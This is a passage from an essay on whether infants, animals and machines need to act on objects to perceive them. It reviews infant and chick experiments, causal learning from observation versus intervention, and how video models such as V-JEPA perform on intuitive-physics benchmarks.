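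This objection weakens the drawbridge experiment considerably, but it has to be made again for each new experiment, because babies also react to impossible events in other displays. Bremner, Slater and Johnson (2015), in *Perception of Object Persistence*, offer a more moderate alternative, in which babies perceive that things persist and don't have to reason from innate knowledge. Whether babies perceive this or infer it matters little for the acquisition claim, provided they did not first have to learn it by handling objects.

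Hildebrandt, Glauer and Kachel (2020), in *Coming from a world without objects*, doubt that babies have objects at all. Their argument resembles Strawson's:

1. Noticing features such as color and shape is easier than treating something as one particular thing.
2. To treat a thing as the same one again, whatever it looks like, a child needs a framework of places and times.
3. Words such as "this" and "that" or "here" and "there" offer a way into such a framework, because their correct use depends on where the speaker is and not on what the thing looks like.
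4. Children master these words only gradually, so babies probably respond to features and patterns of features.

If Hildebrandt and colleagues are right, the looking experiments do not refute Piaget, because the babies in them did not perceive things as objects in the full sense. On their view, handling things would not be enough either, because perceiving objects in this sense requires language.

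Identical objects are the hardest case for this view, as they were for Le Hir and colleagues' program. Hildebrandt and colleagues describe an experiment by Fei Xu and Susan Carey in which ten-month-olds saw an object come out from behind one screen and go back, then an identical object do the same at a second screen. When the screens came away, the babies looked longer if there was only one object. Since the objects looked alike, the natural explanation is that the babies kept track of where each had been. Hildebrandt and colleagues think sensitivity to patterns can explain such results, but here the pattern has to include locations, which comes close to tracking the objects.

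Tests of how babies search with their hands sometimes give the same results as tests of how they look at objects. In a study by Gretchen van de Walle and colleagues, ten-month-olds who had seen two different objects outside a box at the same time kept searching the box if they found only one. When the babies had seen the objects one at a time, twelve-month-olds searched longer but ten-month-olds did not.

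An enactivist could still defend Piaget's late dates by insisting that a long look is not understanding, and that a baby understands an object only when it can find and use it. But a baby can't find or use an object without acting, so the claim that babies need action to acquire this understanding would be partly true by definition, and the experiments could no longer support it.

### Whose movement joins the parts

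In 1983, Philip Kellman and Elizabeth Spelke used looking times to test whether four-month-olds see a partly hidden object as a single object. Babies watched a rod slide back and forth behind a block that covered its middle, until they lost interest. They then saw a whole rod and two short rods with a gap between them, both without the block. They looked longer at the two short rods, as if they had taken the original to be a single rod. When the rod had stood still behind the block, they showed no preference. For some time, babies make little use of how motionless surfaces look when perceiving objects. *Gestalt relations and object perception* describes experiments in which the alignment and similarity of surfaces strongly affected adults' perception of objects, but had no apparent effect on three-month-olds and only a weak one on nine-month-olds.

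In the 1983 experiments the babies sat still, and any movement they saw came from the objects. In 1987 Kellman, Henry Gleitman and Spelke moved four-month-olds in a chair while the rod stayed where it was, so that its image shifted as the viewpoint changed. This did not help the babies see the rod as one object. They did see it as one when it moved in step with the chair, so that it hardly moved relative to them. The babies were not moving themselves, so their own action might still have helped. But they evidently needed the rod to move, and a baby can learn from watching that it is moving.

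Newborns do not seem to join the two parts even when the rod moves. Alan Slater and colleagues found in 1990 that they look longer at the whole rod afterwards, as though they had previously seen two pieces. This changes in the first few months, after babies can move their eyes but well before they can pick up a rod. In 2004 Scott Johnson and colleagues recorded where three-month-olds looked. Babies who saw one rod had looked longer at its visible parts and followed its movement more than babies who did not. Looking this way may help babies to see one rod, or seeing one rod may make it easier to follow. In both cases, success is linked to eye movement and does not depend on using the hands.

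### People born without hands

Adults born without hands provide a stricter test of whether people need to handle objects to perceive them, because they never learned to use hands. The paralysed adults discussed in the dispute over the constitutive claim may have kept skills they learned earlier.

Gilles Vannuscorps and colleagues reported in 2014 on D.C., a man born without arms. He used some everyday objects with his feet but had never been able to use many others that people normally use by hand. The researchers timed him as he named pictures of both kinds. They found no advantage for the objects he knew how to use, though one would be expected if knowing a tool partly consists in knowing how to handle it. Because the same person named both kinds, differences between people can't explain the result, but the study involved only one person and could have missed a small advantage.

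Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza (2016) studied a small group of people born with missing or severely shortened arms. In eight experiments, they were generally as good as other people at recognizing, predicting and remembering what someone else's arms and hands were doing. In most people, pictures of hands and pictures of tools activate overlapping areas of the visual cortex. Ella Striem-Amit, Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2017) found this overlap in four of five people born without hands, though one might expect years of using tools by hand to produce it.

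All five used tools with their feet, so an enactivist can fairly reply that they learned about objects through action, not by watching alone. But D.C. recognized things that he had never used with his hands or feet, so the enactivist must give up the idea that a person's particular skills with a cup determine whether they see it properly. The enactivist can still claim that a perceiver needs *some* history of action, since everyone in these studies had one.

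### Chicks raised with one object

Researchers can control everything a chick sees, which they can't do with a baby, and chicks walk and see well within hours of hatching. Chicks also imprint, becoming attached to the first conspicuous object they see and trying to stay near it. Researchers can therefore tell what a chick recognizes by whether it approaches that object or something similar.

Lucia Regolin and Giorgio Vallortigara used this in 1995 to adapt the half-hidden rod test. They raised chicks with a red cardboard triangle, then offered them two new displays, one in which a bar seemed to cover part of the triangle and one in which that part was missing. The chicks preferred the partly covered triangle, so they apparently saw it as whole. In 2011 Cinzia Chiandetti and Vallortigara let inexperienced chicks choose between two screens after their object had disappeared. The chicks tended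 to go to the screen that was large enough to hide it. A chick that merely headed for the last place it saw the object would not need to consider the screen's size.

In a study published in 2013, Justin Wood raised chicks in chambers where two walls were computer screens. For their first week, the only object they saw was a virtual one, shown from a narrow range of angles. In the second week they could recognize it from angles they had never seen, even though they had never handled it. The chicks could walk about, turn their heads and peck at the screen, but nothing they did moved or turned the object.

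The chicks still needed a certain kind of visual experience. Wood and Samantha Wood later found that chicks recognized objects poorly from new angles if the objects they grew up with did not change smoothly over time. Video could provide the smooth changes these chicks lacked.

A chick's grasp of object permanence seems to depend even less on what it has seen. In a 2024 study, Justin Wood, Spelke and colleagues raised some chicks in a virtual world where no object ever went behind another, and the chicks still passed tests of object permanence. Other chicks saw objects disappear in one place and reappear in another thousands of times, but they still looked for a hidden object where it had disappeared, as chicks raised with normal objects did. A learner that took its expectations only from experience should have learned to expect the object elsewhere.

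An experiment with chicks also challenges the view that individual objects depend on language. In 2009 Rosa Rugani, Vallortigara and colleagues hid two sets of identical balls behind two screens, then moved some from one screen to the other while chicks a few days old watched. The chicks usually went to the screen that hid more balls. Even if they tracked amounts rather than individual balls, they had to update those amounts for things they could no longer see.

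### Innate structure and untrained machines

The chicks' success is enough to refute the acquisition claim, because they have something like object permanence that they did not get from their own interactions with objects. They resemble a robot built with its understanding already installed, which also makes them poor evidence that watching is enough. If chicks hatch expecting objects to keep existing, a system that starts without that expectation might still have to act to acquire it.

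A defender of the acquisition claim could therefore apply it to the species rather than the individual. The chick's ancestors found food and hid from predators, and those whose brains dealt well with hidden objects left more offspring. On this version, action was needed to produce the expectation, but not in the chick's own lifetime. This is plausible as history, but it does not establish that action was the only possible route. Natural selection acts on behavior, so it could hardly have produced any ability in an animal that did nothing. An engineer who builds the same expectation into a machine, or trains a machine to learn it from video, does not have to follow that route.

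It is also hard to say when an animal's experience begins. Van den Berg and Gredebäck cite evidence that human fetuses at 22 weeks already move their hands differently depending on where the movement will end. In many mammals, waves of spontaneous activity cross the retina before the eyes open and may help organize the visual system. A newborn has therefore had some practice at moving, and its visual system has had patterned input that did not come from the world. This is not experience of objects, but it makes "untrained" a poor description of a newborn's brain.

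Evidence that animals need action to perceive objects also wouldn't show that machines do. If kittens couldn't learn to see depth without walking, this might be because they pay little attention to what they don't control, as Walk suspected, or because the relevant parts of their brains change only when they move. A computer program that processes every image it receives has neither limitation, and it can be given far more video than a kitten has time to watch.

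One way around these difficulties is to give an animal and a machine the same experience. In 2023, Lalit Pandey, Samantha Wood and Justin Wood built a virtual copy of the chicks' chamber and recorded what a simulated chick would see as it moved around. They used the images to train vision transformers, a type of neural network for images. The networks had no built-in knowledge of objects and learned from images that came close together in time. Like the chicks, they came to recognize the object from new angles. The images came from a moving viewpoint, but the networks did not choose the movements and received no record of them. So a machine could learn from the chick's views without the chick's actions or innate expectations, at least when the task was to recognize one object from several sides. Recognizing an object is easier than understanding that it still exists when hidden, though, and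 the chicks' expectation that hidden objects persist seems to depend least on what they had seen.

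## What can be learned by watching and what requires intervention

The networks given the chicks' views learned to recognize an object from new angles by watching alone, but some facts about objects do not affect what a watcher sees. If two different worlds would produce exactly the same data, even the most capable learner cannot tell from the data which one it is in. How much can be learned from watching therefore depends on the data as well as on the learner.

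### A cup and its saucer

Suppose a camera points at the door of a café kitchen, where waiters carry the same cup in and out by its saucer. The cup and saucer always move together, and the footage would look the same whether the cup was loose or glued down. A learner with only this footage can't tell whether they are one object or two, and more footage from the same door wouldn't help.

Lifting the cup shows whether it is attached to the saucer, because the saucer either comes up with it or stays behind. A film of a customer lifting the cup shows the same thing, so the learner doesn't have to do the lifting. It may not need anyone to lift the cup at all. If a waiter stumbles and the cup slides off the saucer, the footage contains enough variation to show that the two are separate.

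Varied footage is not always enough, because a hidden cause can move two things at once. Suppose a spoon on the saucer rattles whenever the cup does. The cup may be shaking the spoon, or passing trams may be shaking both. Footage of light and heavy trams would be varied, but the cup and spoon would rattle together in all of it. An intervention would help, such as tapping the cup while the street is quiet. Again, it doesn't matter who taps the cup, as long as the learner sees what happens.

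The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a notation that distinguishes observing from intervening. P(Y | X) is the probability of Y given that one observes X, and P(Y | do(X)) is the probability of Y given that someone makes X happen.

| | Cup glued to saucer | Cup standing loose |
|---|---|---|
| P(saucer moves \| cup moves), from the footage | 1 | 1 |
| P(saucer moves \| do(cup moves)), if someone lifts the cup | 1 | 0.1 |

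If the cup is loose, lifting it does not move the saucer, which moves only if a waiter happens to be carrying it at the time. The camera records the same things in both worlds, even though an intervention would have different effects in each. *Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* (2025) states the general result, which goes back to Pearl, that purely observational data do not, in general, determine the effects of interventions. Using a more powerful neural network does not remove this limitation.

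The qualifier "in general" is needed because a learner may have other information. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists interventions, natural variation and "inductive biases", which are assumptions that rule out some explanations in advance. A learner can also use what it has seen elsewhere. Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering and using Spelke segments*, trained a model on internet videos and had it predict what else in a still picture would move if something pushed one point. A model like this might well guess that the cup is loose, since most cups are, but it would be wrong about a glued cup that looked the same.

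### Symmetries that still images do not reveal

In *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments*, Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2019) give a proof about disentangled representations that seems to support the acquisition claim. These representations are internal descriptions that keep different features of the world in different parts, such as position in one part and color in another. The proof uses a definition by Irina Higgins and colleagues based on symmetries. A symmetry here is a change that affects some features of the world and leaves others unchanged. For example, sliding a cup to the left changes its position but not its color. Symmetries form a mathematical group, which means, among other things, that one can follow another and that each can be undone.

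If w is a state of the world, f(w) is the system's representation of it and g is a symmetry, the representation is disentangled when it meets three conditions:

1. Every symmetry of the world has a matching operation on the representation.
2. f(g·w) = g·f(w). Changing the world and then representing it gives the same result as representing the world and then changing the representation.
3. The representation divides into parts, and each family of symmetries affects only its own part.

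If the cup is loose on the saucer, sliding the cup and sliding the saucer belong to different families of changes, so the representation needs a separate part for each object's position. Gluing the cup to the saucer leaves only one family and one position. The definition therefore distinguishes one object from two, but a learner must know which changes are possible before it can apply the definition.

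Caselles-Dupré and colleagues prove that a learner cannot get this knowledge from an unordered set of still images. Their example is an agent that can change its color. In one world, an action turns it from red to green, green to blue, and blue to red. In another, the same action reverses the order. Both worlds can produce the same still images, yet a representation that meets the second condition in one world fails it in the other. Their formula gives at least five such alternatives for three colors. That seems too many, because most of the orders it counts are the same cycle starting from a different color, but the proof needs only one alternative.

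The proof is sound but narrower than the title suggests. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues use "interaction with environments" to mean training on transitions, which include the actions taken, rather than on still images. The theorem places no condition on who performed those actions.

The experiments used a disc that moves left, right, up or down and reappears on the opposite side when it leaves the edge. An image model trained on still pictures learned to represent the disc's horizontal and vertical position with two numbers. But the model did not show what a step would do, for instance that a step to the right from the right-hand edge puts the disc on the left. A separate network then learned this from transitions.

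They then trained a single system on 15,000 transitions to learn the positions and the effects of the actions together. They wanted each action to be a simple linear operation, meaning multiplication by a fixed matrix. Two numbers are too few for this, because multiplying a number by the same factor again and again never takes it through several different values and back to the start. A point on a circle can make this trip. If there are N horizontal positions, position x becomes

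(cos(2πx/N), sin(2πx/N))

and a step to the right rotates this point by a fixed angle. The vertical position needs two more numbers, which makes four. The system learned matrices very close to the ideal rotations, with a mean squared difference of around 0.0001. A model trained on still images, with four numbers available, used only two of them.

The researchers had helped the system, however, by designing the matrices so that horizontal steps could change only one pair of numbers and vertical steps only the other. When they let the system learn the matrices without this restriction, it could still represent what each action did, but it mixed horizontal and vertical position together. The system learned from the transitions how the world changes, but the researchers supplied the division into parts. This is a significant gap for a theory of objecthood, since dividing a scene into parts that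 can change separately is much of what an agent must do to have objects.

The disc is also the agent, and its world contains nothing else. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues point out that adding an object would break the group structure whenever the agent came close to it, and that irreversible actions such as eating something are not symmetries. Breaking a cup would be another example. Later work such as *Groupoid-Based Internal State Representations for Reinforcement Learning with Local Symmetries* (2026) tries to handle symmetries that hold only in part of a world.

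### Whether recorded transitions are enough

In these experiments, a stored dataset of recorded transitions was enough for the system to learn. It never chose a step itself, much like the program that Le Hir and colleagues used to find shapes in a grid.

The record doesn't even have to include the actions. *Linear Disentangled Representations and Unsupervised Action Estimation* (Painter, Hare and Prügel-Bennett, 2020) trained a system on pairs of images from before and after an action. A small network guessed which of a few possible operations had taken place, and it learned from whether the guess helped to predict the second image. In the disc world, the system scored 0.96 on a measure of how far different movements affected separate parts of the representation, where 1 is perfect. The system with labelled actions scored 0.99, and standard models trained on still images generally did worse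 and were less consistent.

Painter and colleagues' system found all four kinds of change in a harder set of images, in which shapes moved in two directions, rotated and changed size. It learned too few distinct rotations, because a square or an oval looks the same after certain turns. It also did worse as more actions separated the two images. Both problems come from what the images show. A learner that produced the same images by its own actions would at least know that it had turned the square.

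A system could learn from unlabelled recordings that discs move right in equal steps and still not know which of its own motor commands would produce such a step. To find out, it would have to try some commands or be told by someone who knew.

Recordings can also help real robots. Turning a drawer around on a table changes both how it looks to a fixed camera and the direction in which a robot has to pull to open it. In *MIRROR*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a system to learn how images and commands change together, using recordings of a scripted controller with 100,000 transitions for each of four simulated tasks. This knowledge raised the average success rate of robots that learned by imitation from 80.48% to 85.12%. But the researchers told the system in advance that the relevant symmetries were rotations in a plane. They also had to penalize the solution in which rotations change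 nothing, because it fits any recording perfectly.

So far, the symmetry argument does not support the acquisition claim. But in all these studies, the researchers tested the system in the kind of world the recordings covered, and an agent will also meet things whose workings nobody has recorded.

### Learning to experiment from recorded experiments

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether an agent could learn from recordings how to find things out for itself. They compare this to becoming a scientist by reading a textbook about past experiments. Their agent faced a series of systems, each with five variables. Which variables affected others, and how strongly, differed from one system to the next. Each intervention set one variable to 4 or −4.

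The recordings came from an expert program that first intervened on each variable in turn to see what else changed. It then received a goal, such as making E as high as possible, and chose the best intervention. The agent learned only to predict the expert's actions and took none of its own during training.

An agent can be expected to succeed because the experimenting phase is almost the same every time and therefore easy to copy. An agent that copies it in a new system will have seen everything it needs to work out the causes. It could then, in principle, choose as the expert would, provided it has learned how.

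To find out whether it had, Lampinen and colleagues made sure that D never affected E in training, even indirectly. In the test systems, D was the main influence on E or lay on the path from the main influence to E. The agent experimented, discovered the link between D and E, and earned nearly the best possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's more often than they matched those of simpler rules, such as repeating whatever had produced the highest value of E or choosing the variable most strongly correlated with E. In a version with ten variables, five of them marked as relevant, it learned to experiment on exactly those five, even when that combination of variables had never appeared in training.

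This worked only with varied recordings. The main training set included 1,277 different arrangements of causes, and the agent generalized less well with 428 and poorly with 195.

The agent also had to experiment during the test. It did much worse when the researchers removed the experimenting phase, and letting it watch the variables change on their own instead helped only somewhat. Watching an expert experiment on the new system would probably have been enough, since the agent would have had the same information, but this comparison didn't test that.

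In the café example, these results suggest that a robot could learn from films of people picking things up that lifting a cup shows whether it is attached to its saucer. To find out whether a particular cup is attached, the robot would still have to lift it or see someone else do so. That does not support the acquisition claim, because the robot could still have learned from films what to check and how.

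In a more realistic task, the agent saw a scene of objects that differed in color, shape and texture. It earned a reward for picking the object that was unique in one of these features, but it had to work out which feature mattered. It could test its guesses by using a magic wand to change an object's features. During training, the agent also learned to predict short explanations, for example that the hidden feature was shape and that this object was the only square. Agents trained without explanations learned the task less readily and generalized less well.

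Explanations can even supply information that the recorded events lack. In another experiment, every rewarded object in training was unique in color, shape and texture, so watching could not reveal which feature mattered. Once the unique color, shape and texture no longer belonged to the same object, agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape chose by shape, and those that had learned to predict explanations about texture chose by texture. Similarly, a waiter who says that the cup is loose gives a learner information that footage from the kitchen door does not contain.

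Lampinen and colleagues also tested a language model with 70 billion parameters that had learned only by predicting text. They described the wand task in words and gave the model four worked examples in which only two of the features mattered. The model could then identify the third feature by experimenting, but only when the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. They conclude that "Passive data is not necessarily strictly observational", since it can include the results of other people's experiments.

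The systems in the paper had few variables and no causal loops, the possible experiments were limited, and each agent had exactly the inputs and outputs its task required. The paper does not claim that passive learning is as good as active learning, or that hidden causes are no longer a problem.

### Predicting a traffic light

Goddu, Noë and Thompson (2024), in *LLMs don’t know anything*, argue that prediction cannot amount to knowledge of causes. They imagine someone who sees a repeating sequence of green, yellow and red lights on a wall. That person can predict the next color without knowing that a traffic light outside produces the sequence, or what would change it. Goddu and colleagues conclude that prediction, however many observations it draws on, cannot support a grasp of "making" or "doing", which they regard as the basis of our knowledge of the world.

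Rafiee and Sutton extend the argument from language models to systems that generate video. They think that if a traffic light breaks down, or if someone has to stop the traffic or find the fault, a system that has only learned the pattern "has nothing to fall back on", whereas an enactive system could intervene and explore.

The example is convincing for the lights on the wall. But the traffic light might be controlled by a timer, or by a sensor under the road that has so far detected only steady traffic. Both would produce the same sequence, so watching the light would not reveal which one controls it. Holding back the cars would, because the sequence would change only if there were a sensor. The cup and saucer example raises the same problem.

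But the conclusion covers *all* observations, including those of people intervening. A year of film from the junction might include power cuts, repairs and pedestrians pressing the crossing button. To predict the lights well after someone presses the button, a learner would almost certainly have to learn what the button does. Lampinen and colleagues' agent is a stronger counterexample. It trained on the five-variable systems only by predicting an expert's next action, yet it could find out what would change a system it had never encountered and then change it.

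Goddu and colleagues could reply that the agent started with the most important part. It had one output for every possible intervention, so it never had to discover that it could make a difference to anything. The experiment does leave that discovery out, but they also write that people develop the concept of a cause from experience of "our own and others' goal-directed actions". If other people's actions count, it is hard to see why recordings of them shouldn't, and the traffic light gives no reason to think they don't.

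The argument identifies a real weakness in systems trained on prediction, because a system can predict well while being wrong about what its actions do. Resani and Shi (2026) demonstrate this in *Do-JEPA*, using a simulated world with four objects and three irrelevant variables that usually changed along with the action. They trained world models to predict what happens next. One model had to assign each action to a single place in its representation, and in every test case it assigned the action to an irrelevant variable. The model with the lowest prediction error did not represent where an action took effect.

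To address this, they run the simulation twice from the same state, once with the action and once with a reference action, usually doing nothing. The difference between the two outcomes is what the action caused. After learning from these differences, the model identified the object that the action directly changed in 99.95% of cases, even though the researchers had adjusted another setting at the same time. They also used images of an agent pushing a block to compare two models that had seen the same pairs of runs. The model that also learned from the differences made 28.4% smaller errors in predicting the effects of actions. In both tests, the simulator supplied the interventions, and the learner chose none.

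Even with such paired runs, when several steps of cause and effect took place between observations, it was impossible to tell from the data whether A had moved B and B had moved C, or A had moved both. The model's accuracy in identifying direct links fell steeply, while its prediction error hardly changed. An agent that acted for itself but observed just as rarely would have the same difficulty.

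### What live action adds

An agent that can act can choose the intervention that answers its question, instead of relying on whatever someone happened to film. Suppose there are twenty pairs of touching things on a table, and each day a passer-by picks a pair at random and tries to separate it. After twenty days, about seven pairs would, on average, remain untested. The agent could test all twenty with twenty lifts. This is a good practical argument for intervention, and Lampinen and colleagues cite evidence that active learning can be considerably more efficient for people, animals and machines. The agent could ask someone else to do the lifting, but it has to influence what happens next.

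Live action also exposes an agent's mistakes. A robot might learn to pick up cups from films of people who almost never drop one. If it grips a little too low and the cup tilts, it faces a situation the films do not cover. Its next movement is then likely to be worse, and the errors build up. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it difficult to learn from successful examples alone. Rafiee and Sutton take up David Silver and Sutton's argument that an agent's data must keep improving along with its abilities, so the agent must gather data from its own experience. This matters more for skill than for objecthood, since a robot can drop a cup and still correctly distinguish it from its saucer.

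An agent's subtlest advantage is that it can know why an action took place. Suppose seven in ten of the café's cups are loose and the rest are glued to their saucers. The waiters know which are which and only ever lift the loose ones. A film of the waiters shows many interventions, but the cup comes away from its saucer every time. A learner watching it would conclude that all the cups are loose, when only 70% are. Lampinen and colleagues discuss work by Pedro Ortega and others on this problem, in which a system that imitates experts goes wrong because the experts had information it lacked.

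A robot that lifted cups at random would arrive at about 70%, because nothing about a cup would affect whether the robot chose it. A learner could get the same result from a film of a customer lifting cups at random, provided it knew that the customer was choosing at random. A robot that lifted only the cups it already expected to be loose could be misled in the same way as a learner watching the waiters' film. Acting for oneself therefore helps here because a learner that acts usually has reliable information about how the actions were chosen, which recordings often lack.

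The same information helps an agent tell its own effects from other changes. If the spoon rattles just as a robot taps the cup, a passing tram may have caused the rattle instead of the tap. Outside a simulator, the robot can't replay that moment without the tap. But it can tap again at times it chooses and compare what the spoon does then with what it does when the robot keeps still.

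## What video models learn about objects without acting

A system that learns only from video lacks the advantages of live action, but a large amount of video can make up for some of them. Researchers have trained systems on more than a million hours of video and then shown them impossible events, as psychologists do with babies. If such a system treats a cup hidden behind a book as still there, that is evidence against the acquisition claim.

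### Predicting the hidden parts of a video

The best-studied system of this kind is V-JEPA (Video Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture), which researchers at Meta developed. Its neural networks start with random settings, so it begins without the expectations about objects that chicks seem to hatch with. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, describe its training, which repeats these steps on one clip after another:

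1. The program cuts a three-second clip of 16 frames into 1,568 patches, each 16 by 16 pixels and two frames long.
2. It hides large blocks of the picture, in the same place for the whole clip.
3. A network called the encoder turns the visible patches into features, which are lists of numbers that describe them.
4. A second encoder, whose settings are a slowly changing average of the first one's, receives the whole clip and produces features for the hidden patches.
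5. Another network, the predictor, guesses the hidden patches' features from the visible ones.
6. The program adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to bring the guess closer to the features from step 4.

The quantity that training reduces is

‖p(f(visible patches)) − f̄(whole clip)‖₁

where f is the encoder, f̄ is the averaged encoder and p is the predictor. The bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences, counted only over the hidden patches.

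V-JEPA predicts features rather than pixels because many pixel-level details are unpredictable. To predict the pixels in a video of a tree in the wind, a model would have to predict how every leaf moves, whereas features can represent the tree without that detail.

After training, the researchers leave the networks unchanged and hide future frames instead of a block of the picture. The model might receive two frames and predict the features of the next fourteen. Its prediction error, or surprise, is the difference between the predicted features and those the encoder produces from the actual frames. The researchers slide this window along the video and average the errors. They do the same for a matched video in which something impossible happens, and the model passes if its average error is higher for the impossible video. This is a violation-of-expectation test that uses prediction error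 instead of looking time, and guessing would score 50%.

### Results on the first benchmarks

Garrido and colleagues tested V-JEPA on three sets of videos. It picked out the impossible video in 98% of pairs from IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes where objects vanish, change shape or jump from one place to another. It scored 66% on GRASP, which is also computer-generated, and 62% on InfLevel, which uses filmed scenes. VideoMAEv2, a model that predicts pixels, did little better than untrained networks. The same was true of two language models that accept video, though both are now old.

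The averages combine very different scores on different kinds of events. For a more detailed comparison, Garrido and colleagues trained a somewhat smaller V-JEPA five times on instructional videos. On object permanence it scored 86% on IntPhys, 71% on GRASP and 72% on InfLevel, while untrained networks scored between 51% and 54%. It also did well on GRASP's tests of gravity (75%) and of whether unsupported objects fall (98%). It did not do significantly better than untrained networks on GRASP's tests of collision, solidity and constant color, or on InfLevel's tests of solidity and gravity.

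InfLevel's solidity and gravity tests were unfair to V-JEPA because they depend on an earlier clip that introduces the objects, and the model can take in only a few seconds of video at a time. Its poor result on GRASP's collision test is more relevant, since an enactivist would expect a learner that has never pushed anything to have trouble with collisions. Garrido and colleagues suggest that an agent may have to interact with objects to learn how objects interact with each other. But they also note that collisions may be rare in the training videos, and they suspect that the model receives too few frames per second to follow them. V-JEPA's better score on support also counts against the enactive explanation, because support depends on contact too.

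The kind of video mattered more than the amount. A model trained on only 128 hours of instructional video, repeated until it had processed the equivalent of 30 years, still scored above 70% on every IntPhys property. A model trained only on Something-Something scored close to chance, although that collection has about 200,000 clips of a few seconds each and is probably longer than 128 hours. The clips show people doing things such as uncovering or throwing an object, so watching people handle objects is evidently not enough by itself, at least in clips this short.

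Garrido and colleagues conclude that a system can come to understand intuitive physics without built-in knowledge of objects. Given the results on these three benchmarks, this is fair for permanence and continuity.

### A harder benchmark

Some of the same researchers then made a more demanding test, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025). They used a video game engine to produce 1,416 realistic videos about object permanence, solidity, continuous movement and unchanging shape. In every scene the object goes out of view, often because the camera turns away, and it usually stays hidden for longer than in earlier benchmarks.

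The videos come in sets of four, so that the same event is possible in one setting and impossible in another. For example, a silver ball can roll straight down a path if the path is clear, but not if a brick is in the way. A model therefore can't succeed by learning that one type of movement is always impossible.

| | IntPhys (%) | IntPhys 2, main set (%) | IntPhys 2, held-out set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
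| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| Cosmos (predicts the next piece of video) | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| VideoMAEv2 (predicts pixels) | 59.4 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (a 2025 language model) | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| People | – | 96.4 | 92.4 |

V-JEPA 2 is a successor of V-JEPA that researchers also use to control robots. Its score on the held-out set amounts to 97 correct pairs out of 172, and someone guessing would do at least that well about one time in eighteen. Its score on the main set is further from chance, but Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best run. People had a harder task than the models because they judged one video at a time, without a matching video for comparison.

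This is a steep fall from 98%, and it could mean that the original result depended on the scenes being simple. Memory could also explain it. Bordes and colleagues say one likely reason is that objects stay out of view for longer, since a model that works on a few seconds of video may no longer have the object in its input when the answer appears. That would be a serious limitation, but it has little to do with whether the model can act.

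Meta keeps the correct answers for the held-out set private, so the only way to get a score is to submit a model's answers to Meta's *Leaderboard*, which anyone can do.

### Video from children's heads

Video filmed from a baby's own head may be better training data than instructional videos. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained a V-JEPA model on 472 hours of video from cameras that three children wore for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. They compared it on IntPhys 2 with V-JEPA 2, which was trained on 1.73 million hours of video. Su and colleagues describe their data as 0.01% of that amount, but 472 divided by 1.73 million is about 0.027%.

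The model trained on the children's video scored 50%, and a pixel-predicting model trained on the same video scored 53%. The V-JEPA model trained on 128 hours of instructional video scored 54%, and V-JEPA 2 scored 52%. Su and colleagues conclude that changing the amount and kind of video may not be enough. They suggest adding data about movement, because children may learn physics partly by relating what they see to how they move.

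The suggestion is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't support it over the alternatives. All four models scored close to chance, including one trained on thousands of times more video, so comparing them can't show what any of them lacked. Also, 472 hours is only about 39 days of a child's life, at twelve waking hours a day.

The model may not even have been trained on all of those hours. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, estimate from the released model's stored settings that it processed about 260 hours of video in total, so it can have been trained on little more than half the footage. The model with 128 hours of instructional video had far more training. More training might not have helped on IntPhys 2, where that model did hardly any better, but the difference in training makes it hard to judge how useful the children's video is.

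Children also produce such video by turning their heads and picking things up. The camera recorded the results of a child's actions but not the actions themselves, and the model could not try actions of its own. The footage therefore counts as plain video in the earlier comparison of learning conditions, even though it looks like an agent's experience.

### What prediction error measures

All these scores are based on the assumption that a model's prediction error is a response to violations of physical laws. But the error can also be large because a scene is complicated, moves quickly or has unusual colors.

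Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, tested the assumption with simulated scenes of a falling ball. Half the scenes had a solid platform under the ball, and the other half had an opening. The ball either stopped at the height of the platform, which is physically possible only when the platform is there, or kept falling, which is possible only through the opening.

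V-JEPA 2 made larger errors on average when the ball stopped, whether or not there was a platform. If the model understood gravity, its error would be larger when the ball stopped over the opening but smaller when it stopped on the platform. The error depended on how the ball moved, not on whether the movement was possible. When Hristov and colleagues used a single error cutoff across all scenes to flag impossible events, the model was right 53.9% of the time and wrongly flagged about 69% of the normal videos. In a separate test, changing the colors throughout a video reduced the error.

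A high error may also come from a part of the picture unrelated to the impossible event. Xu and Cai marked where and when each impossible event became visible, then compared the error there with the error over the whole video. They trained a V-JEPA model on BabyView, another collection of head-camera video from young children. Early in training, the two measures gave different results for 43 of 150 pairs (28.7%). The whole-video measure was right for 66 pairs and the local measure for 71, both below chance.

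The model that Su and colleagues had trained scored about 80% on one set of tests of continuous movement when Xu and Cai used the whole video, but only 54% when they looked at the place where the object did something impossible. Most of its apparent success must have come from other parts of the video. But V-JEPA's score on the same tests rose from about 68% to 73% when they looked only at that place.

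*Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (2026) describes a shortcut in the original IntPhys benchmark and introduces a corrected version. The impossible videos in the original contain a splice where the fine noise in the image changes, so a model could react to the noise without detecting that a ball had vanished. The splice can't explain V-JEPA's gains on permanence in GRASP and InfLevel, but it does make the model's 98% on IntPhys less impressive.

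The GRASP score has a different weakness. For each property, Garrido and colleagues gave the model whatever number of frames produced the highest score. They argue that this shows whether the model has the necessary information at all. When *Time-JEPA* (2026) retested the original V-JEPA on 2,048 GRASP pairs with two frames every time, the model scored 50.7%. But Garrido and colleagues had also tried a fixed number of frames and found only a small drop. The two studies also averaged their results and compared features in different ways, and it isn't clear which difference explains the lower score.

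### What happens to a hidden ball

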